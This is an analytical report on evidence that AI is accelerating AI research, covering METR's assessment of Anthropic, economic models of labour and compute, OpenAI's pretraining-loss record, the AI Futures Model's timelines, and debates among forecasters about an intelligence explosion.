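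METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's summary. A shortage of computing could still limit the current pace, since research can accelerate despite a shortage if the company keeps adding machines. One researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's reply to METR. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them was to preventing further acceleration.

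Anthropic's public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

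### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that it would have to speed them up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step separates methods from machines. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better methods, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. All the extra progress must therefore have come from methods. If methods supplied a share s of the earlier growth, measured in logarithms, then doubling the total requires them to improve

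1 + 1/s

times as fast as before. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra gives roughly the same range and widens it to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. This step assumes that a point on the index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If reinforcement learning made points easier to gain, methods in general needn't have sped up so much.

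Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine according to the Cobb–Douglas formula (r = 0). If compute keeps growing at its previous rate, research output rises with the square root of the extra labour. Speeding up progress on methods by a factor of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, but calls it very uncertain.

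This adjustment could easily be larger. Suppose methods used to improve threefold a year while combined research inputs grew 2.8-fold, as in one of the earlier calculations, and methods now improve 2.5 times as fast. The company would then need 6.25 times the labour when the acceleration starts, about 10 times after two months and nearly 30 times after six. Few people at Anthropic would claim a 30-fold gain, so either ideas are not getting harder to find that quickly or something besides labour has contributed.

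A factor of ten here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have got the same effect by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for such claims. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between keeping the AI and having staff who work four times as fast without it. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were already providing a gain that large.

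By October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model gave them an average speed-up of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the two numbers don't support each other much. The staff estimate came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The polls also asked about speed, and METR expects questions about speed to produce higher figures than questions about value.

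The amount of code gives a lower estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic each produced about eight times as many lines a day as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to be half of a researcher's work and combines with the other half by the same Cobb–Douglas formula, eight times the code multiplies research labour by √8, or 2.8. For a tenfold gain, output from the other half would have to rise 12.5-fold. The newer models of October may have helped more, but a tenfold gain would still require AI to contribute a great deal outside coding.

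### Whether research compute grew as well

Cotra's second step assumes that research compute stayed on its earlier path. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to add more. His reply uses a similar formula, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this formula, the return on extra compute depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI multiplies labour by K and the price of compute stays the same, the company gains by buying more compute until its compute has also grown by a factor of K. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. In logarithmic terms, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. METR credits 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI's effect on labour and 36% to additional compute.

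Cotra and Tadepalli therefore disagree about how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra calculates that making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In Tadepalli's account, 2.5 times the labour is enough, as long as the company also has 2.5 times the research compute it would otherwise have had.

Intermediate cases are possible too. If x is the extra growth in compute divided by the extra growth in labour, both in logarithms, then

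AI's share = 80% × 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45x)

This figure is 80% if compute did not respond at all and 44% if it kept up fully. It falls below 50% only if x is above 0.73, so Tadepalli's argument holds only if Anthropic made most of the adjustment.

He acknowledges that the price of additional compute may rise, because a company has to compete for more chips or take them from training and customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the joint gain from labour and compute only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He also thinks Anthropic would have moved its chips quickly, because leading companies constantly monitor how they divide them.

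Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of whether its research compute grew faster than the earlier trend. The company spent 3.9 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. R&D's share seems to have risen from about 60% to about two thirds, so spending on R&D compute grew roughly 4.3-fold. Total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year since 2023. Research compute would have had to grow about tenfold to end the year 2.5 times above that trend.

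These figures only weakly support Cotra's assumption. The 60% comes from press reports of company projections, and spending on R&D compute includes final training runs as well as experiments. Spending also rose quickly in the third quarter, to about 2.2 times the average quarter of the first half, whereas the old trend would have given about 1.7. Tadepalli's account may therefore fit the most recent months better than the year as a whole.

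Monthly figures for research compute from before and after October 2025, kept separate from final training runs and service to customers, would largely settle the question. They would need to cover the chips that run AI researchers as well as those that run their experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. It would take repeated snapshots to show whether research compute has been growing faster than before.

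Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's division is more useful for asking what would happen if the company had the same AI but could not get more chips.

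### How low a ceiling the evidence allows

Some economists had expected extra labour to make little difference to AI research unless compute grew faster too. Drawing on the assessment, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that such strong bottlenecks are ruled out, because added labour has already sped up research about twofold. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will hold research back later, which he says was always the more convincing version of the argument.

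The constant-elasticity formula can be used to test this. The table assumes that the staff's estimate of 12 times the labour is correct, that research compute stays on its earlier path, and that labour and compute have equal weights. The last column also assumes that methods supplied between a half and two thirds of earlier progress.

| Ceiling on the research speed-up | Speed-up of research with 12 times the labour | Speed-up of overall progress |
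|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (r = −1) | 1.8 | 1.4–1.6 |
| About 6-fold (r = −0.4) | 2.6 | 1.8–2.0 |
| 32-fold (r = −0.2) | 3.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| None (r = 0) | 3.5 | 2.2–2.6 |

A twofold ceiling is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, because with that ceiling even unlimited labour would raise overall progress to only 1.5 to 1.7 times its old rate. A sixfold ceiling fits the estimate very well, but so do higher ceilings or none at all. Another tenfold increase in labour would make these possibilities easier to distinguish, since research would then go 4 times as fast as before the acceleration with a sixfold ceiling and 11 times as fast with none.

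Two of the earlier doubts weaken the case against a low ceiling. First, if the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR found with all developers included, a twofold ceiling is still possible. Second, Davidson assumes that labour has grown faster but compute has not. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not the same as research compute. If Tadepalli is right that research compute kept pace with labour, research could have sped up 2.5-fold even if the two inputs could not replace each other at all.

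Davidson adds that the assessment can't show how progress would go if training compute were fixed. Anthropic's training runs kept growing during the period, so its researchers could still benefit from methods that work only in larger models. He counts METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck as some evidence against this worry.

He also thinks that progress became somewhat easier, with reinforcement learning as the likely example. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration have more reason to accept this, because they need another explanation for the faster progress.

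### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure, the loss of the company's models after pretraining, and proposed that AI developers use it in shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of such standards outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

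Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The models' log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in earlier sections, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

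When effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss normally falls more and more slowly, because each equal fall requires multiplying effective compute by a larger factor. A sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss therefore suggests that effective compute in pretraining began growing at least seven times as fast, if the relationship between loss and effective compute stayed the same. It doesn't show how much of that came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

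The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough time. This explanation doesn't require AI to have done much of the research.

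The loss record can't distinguish this explanation from a real increase in research productivity, AI assistance from hiring, or better methods from larger runs and better data. Some of the improvement could also be specific to this test, because loss would fall faster on it than on other text if newer models trained on code more like OpenAI's own. The company had trouble with copied test code during GPT-4.5's training, although nobody has shown that this affected the new record.

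Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, mentions the same limitation.

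Conversely, loss can fall faster while capability scores stay on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, says that two capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. The sevenfold figure therefore doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are becoming useful, and it isn't comparable with the 1.9 for Anthropic.

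The training compute of each model in OpenAI's record would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. To separate the effect of AI assistance from that of accumulated human research, OpenAI would also have to disclose when its researchers found the main improvements and what work AI did on them.

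## Forecasts of the pace of AI progress

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed several published forecasts within days. To turn such evidence into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much better AI must become and how quickly it will improve along the way. Suppose AI needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute before it can do all AI research. If training compute and methods each improve threefold a year, the increase takes 3.1 years. If AI assistance makes methods improve three times as fast (27-fold a year), it takes 1.6 years, or 2.1 if training compute stops growing. With no growth in training compute and no help from AI, it takes 6.3 years.

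AI helps research more as it improves, but ideas get harder to find and experiments still need computers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines these effects to forecast dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that would let a company do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

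### Coding, experiments and research taste

The model divides coding into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The tasks are strong complements, so even a few that AI can't do slow down coding as a whole. Coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, so quadrupling the coding labour only doubles the effective labour.

Coding labour and computing together determine experiment throughput, X:

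X = [a(C^0.65)^r + (1 − a)(L^0.5)^r]^(1/r)

C is the computing used for experiments and L is coding labour, both as multiples of today's level. The formula is the constant-elasticity one from the section on economic models, with diminishing returns added to each input. The median estimate of r is −0.155, within the range Davidson defended. The table assumes equal weights (a = 0.5).

| Coding labour | Throughput with today's compute | Throughput with a tenth of it |
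|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 0.45 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 times | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 87 | 20 |

Losing nine tenths of its compute slows a company more when it has plenty of coders, because compute is then the scarcer input. The forecasters are very unsure how much coding labour alone could speed up progress. Their 90% interval for the speed-up from an unlimited supply is 2x to 201x.

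Research taste enters differently:

research effort = taste × X

A median researcher has a taste, or skill at choosing experiments, of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 in the original model. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. The company's taste is the average of everyone still choosing experiments, so it rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers and much faster once AI is better than all of them. Because taste multiplies throughput, doubling taste doubles research effort even if the company gets no more chips. A shortage of compute therefore limits the gains from coders but not from better taste, at least until taste reaches a maximum, which the model sets far above human level.

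As in Jones's model, methods then improve at a rate of research effort ÷ S^β, where S is their efficiency so far and β reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. If taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate. This happened in 38% of simulations with the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, used in early 2026.

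A lot therefore depends on whether AI's taste improves in this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. The same model scored near chance on Baig and colleagues' safety proposals, which have no checkable answers.

### What happens with a tenth of the computing

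In the first version of the model, a new method immediately improved everything the company had ever trained. Since August 2026, the modelled company has had to spend computing on training before it benefits from a new method. This change lengthens the forecast takeoff, the period from automated coding to superhuman AI. It also makes the model more useful for studying the effects of a sudden loss of chips.

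One set of simulations compared freezing a company's compute at a milestone with cutting it to a tenth at the same point, evenly across experiments, AI researchers and training. With the cut, later milestones took about six times as long to reach, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

A short calculation shows why the answer is less than ten. Suppose the cut makes progress N times slower. At any given level of skill, the smaller company has a tenth of the training compute, but its progress is only N times slower, so its methods must be 10/N times as good. It has used up more of the easy ideas to get there, which slows further research by (10/N)^β. If the cut also reduces research effort directly by a factor of q, then

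N = q × (10/N)^β, which gives N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

The table's last row has a q of about 4.5, which gives an N of 6.7 when β is 1. With 100 times today's coding labour and the same β, q is 2.5 and N is 5. N would be close to q if ideas hardly got harder to find, and would approach 10 if they got harder to find very quickly.

The project has used the model to estimate how policies would affect AI progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company now uses 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, most of the delay from such limits comes while AI is still relatively weak. Restricting companies to AI systems at least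 nine months old for research would slow the later stages more. These estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about taste and diminishing returns.

### From August's forecast to November's

In August the model's three forecasters disagreed about when an Automated Coder would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive in October 2070 or later.

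They checked the model against a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, the date would be November 2027. If it were still five months but engineers were only 1.3 times as fast today, the date would be about nine months later than May 2028. A large error in today's speed-up therefore changes the date about as much as a modest error in its growth rate.

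After METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the doubled pace and AI's 80% share of the acceleration that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, close to 2^0.8. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

The team kept only the simulations that reached a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median one, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. The date was later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because the typical simulation that reached 1.7 was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over that period. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, unless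 companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

This is a large change to base on one uncertain number. If the total acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only 1.23. If Tadepalli is right that AI's direct effect on labour explains 44% of a doubling, the factor is 1.36. Selecting simulations that were very unlikely under the model is also risky, because they may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why the model had been so far off.

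Other models give later dates. METR's simplified version, from February 2026, has eight parameters instead of 33 and extends existing trends in compute and methods. Its median forecast for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Most of its simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, without AI taking over all coding or having superhuman research taste.

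ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, splits taste in two. One part is judging whether a small result will hold at full size, which AI can practise because the larger run gives an answer. The other is judging whether a measured gain makes the model better at anything people care about. If both improve as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. Nobody has measured that rate, but the 20-month difference shows how much the forecast depends on it.

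### Kokotajlo, Erdil, Patel and Naam

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo says there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to "melt away relatively quickly". His project's model accounts for a shortage of computing and for ideas getting harder to find, so his forecast depends on better research taste and abundant labour outweighing both constraints for long enough.

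Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%. He says the main disagreement is about the software-only singularity, in which AI systems use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data ever more efficiently. For an explosion, this process would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before it stalled, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that it would. He also co-wrote Epoch AI's earlier argument that the need for experimental data would hold back automated research. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, but by 2027 he already expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

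Dwarkesh Patel said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI has solved famous mathematics problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without first learning to ask deep questions of its own. AI companies mostly want methods that measurably work, so Patel thinks these abilities will be even more valuable to them. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

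His argument is mainly about labour. It assumes that many good combinations of known ideas remain, so diminishing returns don't set in soon, and that companies can measure progress well enough to search for these combinations automatically. Mathematics is an imperfect guide to how much computing that search would take, because a computer can check a proof without training a model, while testing a training method may require training a series of models of increasing size.

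Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway progress at all. In his 2014 essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, he argued that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to design. He noted that companies such as Intel already use thousands of engineers and their own fast chips to design faster ones, and this hasn't caused runaway progress. If the total work needed to reach a given level of intelligence grows with the square of that level, and AI supplies work in proportion to its intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Naam's argument rests on diminishing returns, so it would hold even if labour and experiments were both plentiful. In the economic models' terms, he expects returns to research below 1, which the published estimates don't rule out.

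### When AI can do the research, and what follows

People often use a single date to answer two questions: how soon AI can do the research, and how much progress speeds up once it does. The chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is the chance that AI automates research in time, multiplied by the chance that progress then accelerates enough. Kokotajlo's forecast of above 50% requires both chances to be above 50%, for example 80% and 65%. Erdil's 20% could come from the same 80% for automation and only 25% for acceleration. These component percentages are invented, but they show that Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree completely about when AI will do research. Naam's argument is also about how much progress speeds up, while most of Patel's evidence is about how soon AI can do the research.

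In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (February 2026) observes that many people who seem relaxed about AI now expect very capable systems within a few years. Unlike more worried people, they expect the world to change slowly afterwards. Cotra proposes measuring the speed of change by how many years of ordinary progress AI would produce in one calendar year in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics.

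The METR assessment is mostly relevant to the first question. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the assessment concerns progress towards automating AI research. It can't show whether an automated researcher would soon match experts in fields where the data have to come from the outside world.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that machine-learning researchers make most data improvements themselves, by filtering text better and generating more of it. A study of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which he helped fund, found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The study is good evidence about text that already exists, but weaker evidence about skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down.

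Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up researchers as much as the fastest forecasts require. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That is the gain over GPT-5.2, so the gain over having no AI must be larger, but it would have to be much larger to reach seven times.

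### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

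The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, because its scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. Yet by METR's estimate, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than the scenario predicted. If both comparisons are right, AI began to help researchers a great deal while it was less capable than the forecasters had expected.

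The project's dates have also moved in both directions. The first version of the AI Futures Model put full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027*. Then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. By August, his median was November 2027. This shift of two years within eight months may be a sensible response to evidence, but the next revision could also be large.

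This record should make people less confident in predictions that bottlenecks will slow AI progress. Todd expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software all to keep working until 2028, and so far they have. Confident predictions that one of them would soon stall, or that a chip shortage would cancel out the benefit of AI assistance, have done badly.

But companies also kept adding computing throughout those 18 months, so the forecasts tested what happens when compute and AI assistance grow together. They are little evidence about a company whose AI researchers multiply while its stock of chips stays the same, which is the case that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. A ceiling on the speed of research could also be too high to have had much effect yet. Many of the underestimates probably share a cause, since better models raise both test scores and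 revenue, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

A forecaster with a good record on technical questions may do less well on others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Politics now directly affects the dates being forecast, because governments can limit the supply of chips or the share of them that companies use for research. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.
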